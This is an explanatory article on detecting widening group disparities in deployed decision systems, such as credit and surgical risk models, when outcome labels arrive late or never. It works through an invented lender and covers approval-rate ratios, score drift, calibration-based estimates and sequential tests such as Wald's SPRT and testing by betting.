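# Detecting emerging group disparities in deployed decision systems when outcomes are late or missing

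## How a disparity emerges after launch, and why the outcomes are missing

Fairness monitoring means repeatedly measuring, once a decision system is in use, how its decisions and their outcomes differ between groups of people. A decision system is a procedure that turns data about a person into a decision, or into a score that somebody uses to make one. Colorado lawmakers used a similar definition in May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) applies to computation on personal data whose output makes, guides or assists a decision about an individual, and its list of consequential decisions covers education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services.

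Teams typically audit decision systems for fairness once, at launch, and rarely monitor them again, according to *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). In the paper's example, a credit model passes its audit and is retrained six months later. The gap between two groups' approval rates then widens while overall accuracy, the number on the business dashboard, holds steady. Systems can also stay in use for a long time. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of the credit scores that American mortgage lenders had to use, which dated from the early 2000s and had no approved replacement until 2022.

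A group is a set of people who share a characteristic such as race, sex or age. A label is the recorded outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan or a patient was readmitted to hospital. A disparity is a difference between groups in a stated quantity. The quantity must be stated because the same system can treat groups similarly by one measure and differently by another. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) writes the disparity as Δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ and μ₀ are the averages of the quantity in the two groups, and calls a decision policy fair if the absolute value of Δ is at most some small number ω. This number is the tolerance, the largest disparity that the monitor treats as acceptable. Fairness drift is a change in the size of a disparity over time after deployment. The term comes from medical informatics, where *Open questions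 and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) used it for predictive performance that drifts differently in different groups of patients.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender receives 2,000 applications a month, 1,400 from group A and 600 from group B. A credit model sorts the applicants into three risk bands. Group A has 700 in the low band, 420 in the medium band and 280 in the high band; group B has 200 in each. If given a loan, 4% of applicants in the low band, 10% in the medium band and 25% in the high band would default within twelve months, and at launch these rates are the same for both groups. The lender approves the low and medium bands and refuses the high one.

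The approval rate is 80% for group A (1,120 of 1,400) and 67% for group B (400 of 600). The default rate among the approved is 6.25% for group A (70 of 1,120 loans) and 7% for group B (28 of 400).

The last measure is the share of creditworthy applicants (those who would repay) whom the lender refuses. Even in the high band three people in four would repay, so a cut-off above that band refuses many creditworthy applicants. Each month the lender refuses 210 of Group A's 1,260 creditworthy applicants (17%) and 150 of Group B's 522 (29%).

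*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) uses the term demographic parity for equal approval rates, predictive parity for equal repayment rates among the approved, and equality of opportunity for an equal chance of approval among the creditworthy. The lender meets none of these criteria at launch, even though it treats everyone in the same band alike. A third of group B falls in the high band, compared with a fifth of group A, and that difference is enough to produce gaps of 13 percentage points in approvals and 12 in refusals of creditworthy people. Whether gaps of that size are acceptable is a question for law and policy. Monitoring begins once someone has answered it and set a tolerance, and it tracks changes from then on.

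### Two changes after launch

Change 1 is a fault in the model. After an update, the model rates medium-band applicants from group B as high-risk and the lender refuses them, while medium-band applicants from group A still get loans. Group B's approval rate drops from 67% to 33%. Its default rate among approved borrowers also drops, from 7% to 4%, because only low-band borrowers remain. The update would look like an improvement to anyone who judged it by loan losses, since defaults across both groups fall from 6.4% to 5.9% of approved loans. But the lender now refuses 63% of group B's creditworthy applicants, up from 29%.

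The 180 creditworthy applicants a month who now leave without a loan lose whatever it would have paid for, and the loss can compound. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes a loan that pays for professional training and leads to a raise, so that the borrower comes back as a better risk. A refused applicant comes back without either. The lender also loses, because it has accidentally shut out part of the medium band, which it had judged worth lending to.

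In change 2, conditions in the world change while the model stays the same. Suppose a large employer closes and group B's medium-band borrowers find repayment harder, so their default rate rises from 10% to 20%. The lender keeps approving the same people, so group B's approval rate stays at 67%, but the default rate among those approved rises from 7% to 12%. The share of creditworthy applicants refused rises from 29% to 30%, only because there are now fewer creditworthy applicants in total.

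Here the harm falls on borrowers whose loans are approved, as twenty more people a month take on a debt they fail to repay. According to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), a refused application may lower a person's credit score, but by much less than a default does. The lender also loses money, and the obvious way to stop the losses is to refuse the whole band. That would leave group B almost where Change 1 left it, with 160 creditworthy people a month turned away instead of 180.

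The monthly figures for both changes are below. Group A's never move.

| | Group A | Group B at launch | Group B after Change 1 | Group B after Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,400 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Approved | 1,120 | 400 | 200 | 400 |
| Approval rate | 80% | 67% | 33% | 67% |
| Defaults among the approved | 70 | 28 | 8 | 48 |
| Default rate among the approved | 6.25% | 7% | 4% | 12% |
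| Creditworthy applicants | 1,260 | 522 | 522 | 502 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 210 | 150 | 330 | 150 |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused | 17% | 29% | 63% | 30% |

A rise in defaults need not leave approvals untouched as Change 2 does. Asiaee and Aryan analyse a different kind of shift, in which the proportion of creditworthy people in a group changes while creditworthy applicants go on looking the way they always did, and so do the others. The approval rate is then a weighted average:

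approval rate = π × (share of creditworthy applicants approved) + (1 − π) × (share of other applicants approved),

where π is the proportion of the group that is creditworthy. For group B at launch, π is 0.87, the lender approves 71% of the creditworthy and 36% of the rest, and the formula gives 67%. If π fell to 0.74, so that twice as many applicants would default, the approval rate would fall to 62% with no change to the model, and the share of creditworthy applicants refused would stay at 29%. The extra defaulters in that case look like defaulters, and more of them land in the high band. In Change 2 they look just like the medium-band customers of the month before.

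### Evidence from surgery and property tax

The most detailed evidence that such gaps change in practice comes from *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,739,666 surgical cases from US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. The researchers trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, unplanned readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They then checked the models every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men.

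They followed two versions of each model. They left one unchanged and recalibrated the other whenever a drift detector found that predicted risks were diverging from actual frequencies in the whole patient population. This happened twice for mortality, six times for readmission and four times for pneumonia.

Some gaps were there from the start. Accuracy, the share of cases that the model classified correctly, was higher for women than for men by 12.5 percentage points in the mortality model, 9.6 points in the readmission model and 9.0 points in the pneumonia model. But sensitivity, the share of patients with a complication whom the model had flagged beforehand, was 13.8 points lower for women in the readmission model and 17.9 points lower in the pneumonia model, though the pneumonia estimate is imprecise (95% interval 1.4 to 34.4 points). Women had fewer complications, so a prediction of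 "no complication" was more often right for them, and the models could score well on accuracy while missing a larger share of the women who did fall ill. The gaps by race were much smaller, and the largest gap in accuracy, 2.0 points in the mortality model, favoured Black patients.

Over the following ten years, the accuracy gap between women and men widened for all three outcomes in the models that Davis and colleagues did not update. The clearest change by race was in the pneumonia model, where accuracy fell for everyone but fell further for Black patients. Black patients had started 1.3 points ahead, so the growing gap implies that their small lead became a deficit. The readmission model got worse for Black and White patients at about the same pace, so the disparity did not change.

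Davis and colleagues recalibrated the models for the whole population, which had no consistent effect on the accuracy gaps between groups. In the readmission model, recalibration returned the gap between women and men to about its original size. In the mortality model it slowed the growth of that gap but did not reverse it, and in the pneumonia model it made no detectable difference. Recalibrating the pneumonia model improved accuracy for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap between them.

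In one case, recalibration widened a gap. The pneumonia model's calibration had worsened for men and held steady for women, which had been bringing the two groups closer together. Recalibration helped men more than women, and in later years the calibration gap was wider than in the model left unchanged. This may not count as a loss for women, since the gap had been closing only because the model was getting worse for men, but it shows that the size of a gap reveals little about how well either group is doing. Davis and colleagues suspect that the imbalance in case numbers explains much of the pattern. Their data held 1,580,989 cases from men and 158,677 from women, so a correction fitted to everyone is fitted mostly to men.

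Davis and colleagues call their study exploratory. They tested many combinations of model, metric and group, using a stricter significance threshold (0.01) but no formal correction for multiple comparisons. They also ran the models on records after the fact, so they measured predictive performance but not whether decisions based on a drifting score harmed patients.

In one property tax case, a disparity changed although no model did. Liu studied Cook County, Illinois, where the assessor reassesses homes every three years and the assessed value determines the tax bill. The disparity is measured as a slope, the rate at which the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as homes get more expensive. A negative slope means that the county over-assesses cheap homes, whose owners then pay too much tax. In the southern suburbs, the slope moved from −0.46 in 2017 to −0.38 while the 2017 assessments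 were still in force. It moved because prices between 2017 and 2022 nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods there but rose by about a quarter in the most expensive fifth, so the frozen assessments of cheap homes became less excessive every year.

This drift was toward fairness, but it did not last. When the county introduced a new machine-learning model there in 2023, prices had just stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, and the new values were too high in those areas. As with the lender's Change 2, the cause was outside the model.

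### Why the outcomes are missing

Davis and colleagues had good outcome data because every patient in their study had an operation, and the records showed within thirty days whether a complication had followed. They only had to leave out the last quarter of 2023 so that follow-up could finish. The lender has worse data because a loan's outcome can be delayed, right-censored or never observed, and each problem needs different treatment.

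A delayed outcome will be recorded, but only some time after the decision. The lender's label is default within twelve months, so a loan granted in January gets its final label the following January. The definition of default adds to the wait. Under the international banking rules published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2020), a borrower is in default once a material payment is more than 90 days overdue or the bank considers full repayment unlikely. For consumer loans, a supervisor may extend the 90 days to as many as 180. If the lender uses the 90-day rule, a borrower who stops paying in month three is in default in month six, and one who stops paying in month ten never counts as a default within twelve months.

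Delayed outcomes eventually arrive, but harm can build up in the meantime. Under Change 2, the lender grants 200 loans a month to group B's medium band. Over a year that is 2,400 loans, and 480 of those borrowers will default, compared with 240 before the change. If the lender waits for complete twelve-month labels, it makes all those loans before the first affected month has a final default rate. It can check earlier and more often, which creates more chances for a false alarm, but sequential tests keep that risk under control.

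Looking earlier, though, means working with right-censored outcomes, which are still unknown because the case has not been observed for long enough. *Discrete-Time Survival Modelling with Dynamic Industrial Graphs for Mortgage Credit Risk* (2026) uses the usual notation, in which T is the number of months from the start of a loan to default and C is the number of months until observation of the loan stops. The analyst records the smaller of T and C, with an indicator δ that equals 1 if default came first and 0 if observation ended first. A five-month-old loan in good standing is recorded as (5, 0), which shows that the borrower has got through five months without defaulting, but not whether they will default in the remaining seven months of the twelve-month window. Delay is a feature of the label, whereas censoring depends on when the analyst extracts the data, so the same loan will no longer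 be censored in seven months.

At any moment the lender has about 18,000 loans in this state, roughly twelve months' worth, and the newest are the least informative. Credit analysts picture such data as a triangle, as in *Deriving the term-structure of loan write-off risk under IFRS 9* (2026), because newer loans have shorter histories so far.

The common mistake is to count every loan that has not defaulted yet as a good one. Yin, Amoaba and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting error in *Drift or Immaturity*, using 4.2 million mortgages. They trained models to predict default from these provisional labels, and the predicted default rates for the six youngest years of loans were too low, with a median error of 59–66%. This error is especially harmful for a monitor because a new disparity also shows first in the most recent loans. Group B's rising defaults under Change 2 would at first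 be masked by loans that had not had time to default.

Waiting resolves delay and censoring, but it doesn't help with outcomes that are never observed. A refused applicant has no loan to repay or default on, so the lender never learns which of the people it refused would have repaid. Labels that exist only for cases that received one decision are called selective labels. *The Selective Labels Problem*, the paper that named the problem, uses bail as its example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge releases the defendant. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve. Similarly, patients on whom surgeons chose not to operate have no surgical outcome and do not appear in data like those of Davis and colleagues.

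The lender's three measures differ in the labels they need. Approval rates need none and can be calculated for all applicants on the day of the decision. Default rates among approved applicants need labels that arrive within a year. The share of creditworthy applicants refused depends on whether refused applicants would have repaid, which the lender never observes. The last three rows of the table can be filled in only because the lender is fictitious. At launch, the lender refuses 480 people a month, of whom 360 would have repaid, but it cannot tell from its own records which applicants those are.

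A substitute computed from the approved cases does not help. In their work on selective labels, Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap in equality of opportunity is always zero when measured on approved people alone, because the lender approved everyone in that sample, in both groups. How much one can infer about refused applicants from approved ones is a question of identification, and the answer depends on assumptions about the refused applicants, whose outcomes nobody observed.

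Change 1 makes this worse because it stops the lender from collecting the records that would reveal the fault. Before the update, the lender collected repayment records from 200 medium-band borrowers in group B every month, and 180 of them repaid. After the update it collects none, so its records of new group B borrowers include only low-band customers, 96% of whom repay.

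## Signals available at the moment of decision

On the day of a decision, the lender has the applicant's data, the model's score, the decision itself and, in this example, the applicant's group. The label will arrive a year later at the earliest. Monitoring that starts on the day of the decision can use only the records available then, and the approval rate is the easiest measure to compute from them.

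### Approval rates

One can compare two approval rates by subtracting or dividing them. At launch, the gap between the lender's groups is 13 percentage points and the ratio is 0.83 (66.7% divided by 80%). After Change 1, the model fault, the gap is 47 points and the ratio is 0.42.

The best-known threshold for the ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from American guidelines of 1978 on how employers select staff. Under the rule, a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is a warning sign. The lender passes at launch and fails badly in the first month after Change 1, before a single loan has matured. (What the rule counts for in law, especially outside hiring, is a matter for the section on setting up a monitor.)

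The lender passes only narrowly at launch. It approves 400 applicants from group B a month, and 384 would put the ratio at exactly 0.8. Different people apply each month, so the count varies by chance. If every group B applicant has a two-in-three chance of approval and every group A applicant a four-in-five chance, the observed ratio will fall below 0.8 in roughly one month out of ten even though nothing is wrong. The next section covers this problem.

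Whether to monitor the gap or the ratio between two groups' approval rates depends on how common approval is. In *FairCanary*, Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson (2022) simulated a model that predicts starting salaries for 20,000 job seekers a day. On the second day they introduced a data error that recorded every woman with a postgraduate degree as having only an undergraduate degree, which lowered her predicted salary by $20,000. About 3% of men and 2% of women then had predictions above $200,000, a gap of one percentage point but a ratio of 0.66. Nearly everyone had a prediction above $50,000, and the ratio at that threshold was 0.99. If alerts were set for gaps above 20 percentage points and ratios below 0.8, only the ratio at $200,000 would have triggered one.

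A raw gap can also mislead because the groups apply for different things or in different circumstances. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard example of a university that appears to favour one sex, although each department is fair, because men and women apply to different departments. The usual remedy is conditional statistical parity, which compares approval rates only among people who share some legitimate factor. For the lender, the natural factor is the risk band, and the gap at launch disappears within bands.

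Change 1 is a fault in the bands, so a monitor that conditions on the band the model assigns will show perfect parity both before and after it. To catch the fault, the monitor has to condition on something the update did not change, such as the band a frozen copy of the launch model would have assigned. Medium-band approval is then 100% for group A and zero for group B.

The ratio of approval rates between groups can fall even when the model has not changed. In the shift Asiaee and Aryan describe, the only change is that group B has fewer creditworthy applicants, and its approval rate falls to 62%. The ratio is then 0.78, low enough to trigger a four-fifths alarm. This shows that refusals have risen, but whether they were justified depends on how the refused applicants would have repaid.

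### Scores compared by group

Monitoring scores can reveal disparities that approval rates miss. An approval rate changes only when someone's score crosses the cut-off, so a model can score a whole group slightly lower and leave most decisions unchanged, at least until the lender moves the cut-off.

Lenders already work on drift detection without labels. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025), a paper from American Express, proposes a detector built on statistical process control, the charting methods that factories use to spot a process going wrong. In the paper's simulations, the detector had more power than earlier methods when computing time was limited. But running any such detector on all applicants together dilutes the signal of a problem in one group. Suppose the lender's score is the predicted default rate of the assigned band. Change 1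 then raises the average score from 10.9% to 12.4% across all applicants, but from 13% to 18% in group B.

Ghosh and colleagues compare the groups with each other instead. Their measure, Quantile Demographic Drift (QDD), sorts each group's scores separately and cuts each sorted list into the same number of equal-sized bins. With ten bins, the first holds the lowest-scoring tenth of each group. For each bin b,

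QDD_b = (average score of group 1 in bin b) − (average score of group 2 in bin b).

QDD is in the same units as the score. With a single bin, it is the difference between the two groups' average scores, and with as many bins as people, it compares individuals of equal rank.

The lender's QDD, calculated by subtracting group A's average from group B's in each of three bins, is 0, 3 and 6 percentage points of predicted default at launch. After Change 1 it is 0, 18 and 6. Only the middle third changes, which is where the fault is, while the difference in overall averages rises only from 3 to 8 points.

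A non-zero QDD does not by itself indicate unfairness, since group B's applicants really would default more often at launch (13% against 10%). Ghosh and colleagues offer a version that subtracts the QDD of the training data to isolate the change. They also accept that disparities computed without labels at best approximate the real harm, and advise using QDD alongside measures that need labels.

The evidence for QDD is thin. In the salary simulation, it averaged $156 on the first day and −$8,677 on the day of the error. That is a clear signal, but Ghosh and colleagues used one bin, so they tested a difference in averages, not quantiles. The size of the second figure is also puzzling, because with the paper's mix of four graduates to one postgraduate, the average loss for women would be about $4,000.

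### Outcome rates predicted from the scores

If the scores are calibrated, they can stand in for the labels. A score is calibrated if, among people with a predicted default rate of 10%, one in ten defaults. Adding up the calibrated scores of any group of borrowers then gives the expected number of defaults. The 200 low-band and 200 medium-band loans that the lender grants to group B each month add up to 8 + 20 = 28 expected defaults, or 7%. The lender has that figure on the day it grants the loans.

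Machine-learning researchers use the term unsupervised performance estimation for estimating how well a model performs without labelled outcomes. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (2023) extends one such method, average thresholded confidence. In the original method, the analyst uses labelled data to find the confidence level above which the share of cases equals the model's accuracy, then estimates accuracy on new, unlabelled data as the share of cases above that level.

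The lender can add up the scores of refused applicants in the same way, but nothing in its records can confirm those scores. Group B's 200 high-band applicants have scores of 25%, so 150 of them should be creditworthy. The lender can then estimate the share of creditworthy applicants it refused (29%) without lending to any of the 200.

The table sets the predicted figures for group B beside the true ones, which are available only because the lender is invented.

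| Group B | At launch | After Change 1 | After Change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate as a ratio of group A's | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Average score, group B minus group A | 3 points | 8 points | 3 points |
| Default rate among the approved, predicted | 7% | 4% | 7% |
| Default rate among the approved, true | 7% | 4% | 12% |
| Share of creditworthy applicants refused, predicted | 29% | 61% | 29% |
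| Share of creditworthy applicants refused, true | 29% | 63% | 30% |

Under Change 1 the predictions work surprisingly well. Most high-band applicants would repay, so a large rise in refusals shows up as harm whichever band the model puts people in. But the fault also affects the scores. Based on them, the expected defaults among group B's refused applicants are 100 a month, when the true number is 70, and an analyst could easily conclude that group B had become riskier and that the new refusals were prudent.

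The method fails for change 2, the employer's closure, because it assumes that the link between score and outcome stays the same, and the closure changed that link. The scores of group B's medium band still predict the old default rate, so the lender's forecast is 20 defaults a month too low.

Calibration is a strong assumption even when conditions are stable. *Not Your Grandfathers Test Set* (2020) points out that models can rank cases well and still produce poorly calibrated probabilities. Its remedy is to recalibrate the estimate as new labels come in, but for the lender those labels are a year old. Calibration also has to hold in each group, and in Davis and colleagues' pneumonia model it worsened only for men.

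### An error bound after every event

All of these signals are estimates from a finite number of applicants, so a monitor should attach a margin of error. In *Monitoring Algorithmic Fairness* (2023), Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues designed monitors that do this after every event without access to the model. The researchers treat the decision-maker and its applicants as a Markov chain, a process that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state. These probabilities are unknown, so the monitor estimates them from the events as they come. In the paper's lending example, the chain moves to an applicant's group when the applicant arrives, then to "granted" or "refused", and after a grant to "repaid" or "defaulted".

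For the approval gap it works as follows. The monitor writes each decision as 1 (granted) or 0 (refused), pairs a group A decision with a group B decision and subtracts. Each pair gives −1, 0 or 1, and the average over t pairs estimates the gap. The margin of error, from a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality, is

ε = √( (σ² / 2t) × ln(2/δ) ),

where σ is the width of the range of possible values (here 2) and δ is the accepted chance of error. With δ at 5%, the lender's 600 pairs a month give a margin of 11 points after one month and 3 points after a year. The computation is trivial. The Rust program that Henzinger and colleagues built needed about 13 microseconds per event for this measure.

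*Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the guarantee. A pointwise monitor guarantees that at any one moment, fixed in advance, the interval contains the true value with probability 1 − δ. A uniform monitor makes the stronger guarantee that, with probability 1 − δ, the interval contains the true value at every moment, including all future ones. Someone who checks the monitor every day needs the uniform guarantee, but its intervals are wider. For the lender, the paper's uniform formula gives an interval 24 points wide after one month and 7 points wide after a year.

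Both guarantees hold only if the chain's probabilities stay fixed, and the 2023 paper states that this rules out changes to the decision-maker such as retraining. This seriously limits their use for detecting fairness drift, because drift is the kind of change they rule out. Suppose Change 1 happens after a year of normal operation. One month later the pointwise monitor, which averages over the whole history, reports a gap of 16 points with a margin of 3. That interval still contains the launch gap of 13 points and is far below the current gap of 47. A monthly tally would have come closer to the current gap. A monitor for change has to discard or discount old evidence, as the CUSUM charts described later do.

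The 2025 paper also covers the case where the monitor receives only part of the state, for example the group and the decision but not the credit score. The monitor then needs a bound on the mixing time, which is roughly how long it takes until the chain's state no longer depends on where it started. For a lending model with 171 hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues used a very cautious bound and found that estimating the approval gap to within 0.1 would take about a trillion observations. Even a simpler measure, the probability that the next case is an approved applicant from A minus the same probability for B, would take about four billion. If each application supplies two observations, the lender would need more than 80,000 years to collect them. A tighter bound on the mixing time would reduce these numbers considerably, but the lender would have to know one.

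*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that allows the measured quantity to change. It tracks the gap between two groups' average credit scores while lending changes those scores. The monitor subtracts the change accumulated so far from each observation, averages the results to estimate the starting value, and adds the change back to estimate the current value. It needs a rule that gives the effect of every event on the group's average, for example that one repayment in a group of N people raises it by 1/N. No one could have given the lender such a rule for a software fault or a factory closure. The paper also assumes, for simplicity, that repayment or default happens in the same step as the decision.

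### What remains when nothing is assumed

Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, work out what a monitor can achieve as its assumptions get weaker. They model each decision as a coin toss whose probability of heads may change from one toss to the next. With no assumption about how that probability changes, a monitor can report the exact average of the results so far, because this only requires counting.

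The monitor cannot estimate the long-run average. A counterexample is a process that uses a coin that always lands tails for the first k tosses and one that always lands heads from then on, where k may be infinite. After a thousand tails, the observations do not determine whether the long-run average will be 0 or 1, and more tails do not help. Estimating more requires further assumptions. Every quantity in the scheme can be estimated if the bias never changes, and the current bias can be estimated if it changes by a known rule.

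The lender knows without a model that it approved 200 of 600 group B applicants this month. To claim that it now approves group B at a lower rate, and will continue to, it must also assume that next month's applicants will resemble this month's.

A similar argument applies to Change 2. Whether or not the employer has closed, the same people apply, the model gives them the same scores and the lender makes the same decisions. The records from the decision day are identical in both cases, so no monitor that uses only those records can tell the two cases apart, however many applicants there are and whatever it computes. The first evidence will come from borrowers who miss payments.

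## Testing repeatedly without inflating false alarms

The lender's four-fifths check fails by chance in about one month out of ten. Over a year of monthly checks, the chance of at least one such failure is about 70%. Staff who get false alarms that often will stop acting on them.

The null hypothesis is the claim a test is designed to refute, which in fairness monitoring is usually that a disparity is zero or within the tolerance. The false-alarm rate, written α and often set at 5%, is the probability that the test rejects the null hypothesis when it is true. The tests in introductory textbooks are fixed-sample tests, which keep their false-alarm rate at α only if the analyst decides in advance how many cases to collect and tests once. But a monitor tests again whenever new cases come in, and it has no planned end.

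### What repeated looks cost

Suppose two groups do not differ at all. An analyst tests for a difference at the 5% level and, if the result is not significant, collects more cases and tests all the data again. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated in 1969 how often such an analyst ends up with a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives these figures:

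| Number of tests | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm so far | 5% | 8% | 14% | 19% | 25% | 37% | 53% |

If a lender tests its accumulated data for a disparity every month at the 5% level, and no disparity exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five months and 25% after twenty. If testing continues indefinitely, a false alarm is certain. Twenty tests on fresh data each time would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. The chance is lower with accumulated data because successive tests share most of their cases.

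False-alarm rates are lower for yes/no outcomes when the analyst tests after every pair of cases. Ludbrook's *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation* reproduces part of the 1969 table, where the false-alarm rate after 20 pairs is 10.7% for yes/no outcomes and 24.8% for continuous ones. Small yes/no samples can hardly reach significance (even five pairs that all point the same way give a p-value of 6%). The lender's decisions are also yes/no, but it would test them in batches of hundreds, so the higher figures are the relevant ones.

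In a survey of over 2,000 psychologists, cited in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022), 56% admitted checking for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. This habit can mislead. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* (Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud, 2017) describes four trials of cooling patients after cardiac arrest, which together showed 17% lower mortality at p = 0.05. Guidelines recommended the treatment for ten years, and nobody ran another trial against no cooling in that time. After adjustment for repeated testing and the small number of patients, the interval for the relative risk ran from 0.63 to 1.12, which includes no benefit. When a later trial was added, the pooled result was no longer significant.

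Pocock keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5% by using a stricter significance level at each look, such as 1.58% for five looks or 0.75% for twenty. In a lymphoma trial he analyses, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one drug combination and 31 of 59 to another by the fifth and last look. The difference is significant at the 5% level but not at 1.58%, so he calls it interesting but inconclusive. The analyst must fix the number of looks beforehand, which suits a clinical trial much better than a credit model that may run for years.

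### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

The oldest solution comes from wartime quality control. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which compares two exact hypotheses after every case. For the lender, the null hypothesis is that group B's approval rate is still two-thirds, and the alternative is that it has dropped to one-third, as it does under Change 1, the model fault. The analyst also chooses β, the acceptable chance of missing a real change.

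1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each decision, multiply the ratio by the probability of that decision under the alternative, divided by its probability under the null hypothesis.
3. If the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, reject the null hypothesis and stop. If it falls to β/(1 − α), accept the null hypothesis and stop. Otherwise, wait for the next case.

With α at 5% and β at 20%, the thresholds are 16 and 0.21. Under these two hypotheses, each refusal doubles the ratio and each approval halves it, so the test raises an alarm once refusals outnumber approvals by four and gives the all-clear once approvals outnumber refusals by three. After Change 1, the test takes ten applications on average, or half a day's worth from group B.

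Wald's thresholds are approximate because the likelihood ratio moves in jumps and can overshoot them. Here the ratio has to fall to 0.125 before the test stops without raising an alarm, and the true error rates are 5.5% for false alarms and 12% for missed changes.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no test with error rates as low as the sequential probability ratio test's needs fewer cases on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. But the proof applies only when one of those hypotheses is true, and the lender cannot know beforehand how much a fault will change the approval rate.

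### The maximised ratio in vaccine safety

Vaccine safety teams have the same problem, since nobody knows in advance how much a vaccine might raise the risk of a side effect. The Vaccine Safety Datalink is a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and several health maintenance organisations. According to *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, in 2005 it adopted rapid cycle analysis, in which analysts repeatedly test incoming health records in the first months after a vaccine's approval.

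The usual test is the maximised SPRT (MaxSPRT). At each look, the analyst finds the size of effect θ that fits the data best, and computes

log-likelihood ratio = log( probability of the data under the best-fitting θ / probability of the data if θ = 0 ),

which counts as zero if the best-fitting effect is in the harmless direction. This is the formula in *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*. Suppose the lender refuses 10 of the next 20 applicants from group B, when the launch rate would give about 7. Wald's ratio stands at exactly 1, because the data lie midway between the two rates he has to choose from. The maximised ratio takes the refusal rate to be one-half and comes out at 3.2 in favour of a change.

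The best-fitting alternative always fits at least as well as the null hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio leans towards an alarm even when nothing has changed. Analysts therefore compute a critical value before surveillance starts, based on the type of model, α, the number of planned tests and the number of cases they expect at each one. Many also use an alpha-spending function, which sets in advance how much of the permitted 5% false-alarm risk each test may use. *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* describes a version in which the amount used depends on the share of the total information that has arrived. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* reports a system of this kind, in which researchers compared illness rates after vaccination with background rates every month and ran further analyses whenever a signal crossed the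 threshold.

These schedules assume that old records do not change. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls this the anchoring assumption. A lender's approval records satisfy it fairly well, but its repayment records do not, because they change as loans age.

Correcting for repeated looks does not help if the baseline is wrong. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an early trial of the Datalink's method on vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The older whole-cell vaccine appeared to carry a lower risk of seizures than its acellular replacement, the opposite of what the team expected. Recorded seizure rates had changed substantially over time, most likely because data collection had improved. A monitor that compares two groups over the same period avoids this problem if the trend affects both groups alike.

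### Testing by betting

MaxSPRT needs a special critical value because it uses an alternative chosen after seeing the data. In testing by betting, the analyst chooses an alternative before seeing each observation, so one simple threshold stays valid for as long as the test runs. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to fairness.

Imagine a sceptic who doubts that the lender approves both groups at the same rate. She starts with a wealth of 1. Before each pair of decisions, one from group A and one from group B, she chooses a bet λ between −1 and 1. Then she sees the decisions, Y_A and Y_B (1 for approved, 0 for refused), and multiplies her wealth by

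payoff = 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B).

If λ is 0.5, she gains 50% when the lender approves only the group A applicant, loses 50% when it approves only the group B applicant, and keeps what she has when the two decisions agree. Her wealth after t pairs is the product of the payoffs. If the approval rates are equal, the two kinds of disagreement are equally common and the average payoff is 1, however she bets. If the rates differ and she bets in the right direction, her wealth tends to grow exponentially.

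A theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939 turns the game into a test. Ville's inequality states that if the null hypothesis is true, then

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

Suppose the sceptic stops as soon as her wealth reaches 20. In a fair game, her average final wealth cannot exceed the 1 she started with. But if she reached 20 in more than 5% of games, those games alone would push the average above 1. So an analyst who rejects the null hypothesis when wealth reaches 20 will raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time, even after checking continuously for years. Ramdas and colleagues call the general form of this measure of evidence an e-process. When the null hypothesis covers many distributions, they describe an e-process as the sceptic's smallest wealth across many simultaneous games, one against each distribution.

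Wald's ratio is also a wealth process. In the lender's case, each refusal doubles it and each approval halves it. At launch the average factor is (1/3 × 2) + (2/3 × 1/2) = 1, so the bet is fair. The main difference is that Wald's test can end by accepting the null hypothesis, whereas a betting test stops only if it rejects, which suits a monitor better.

### Choosing the bet

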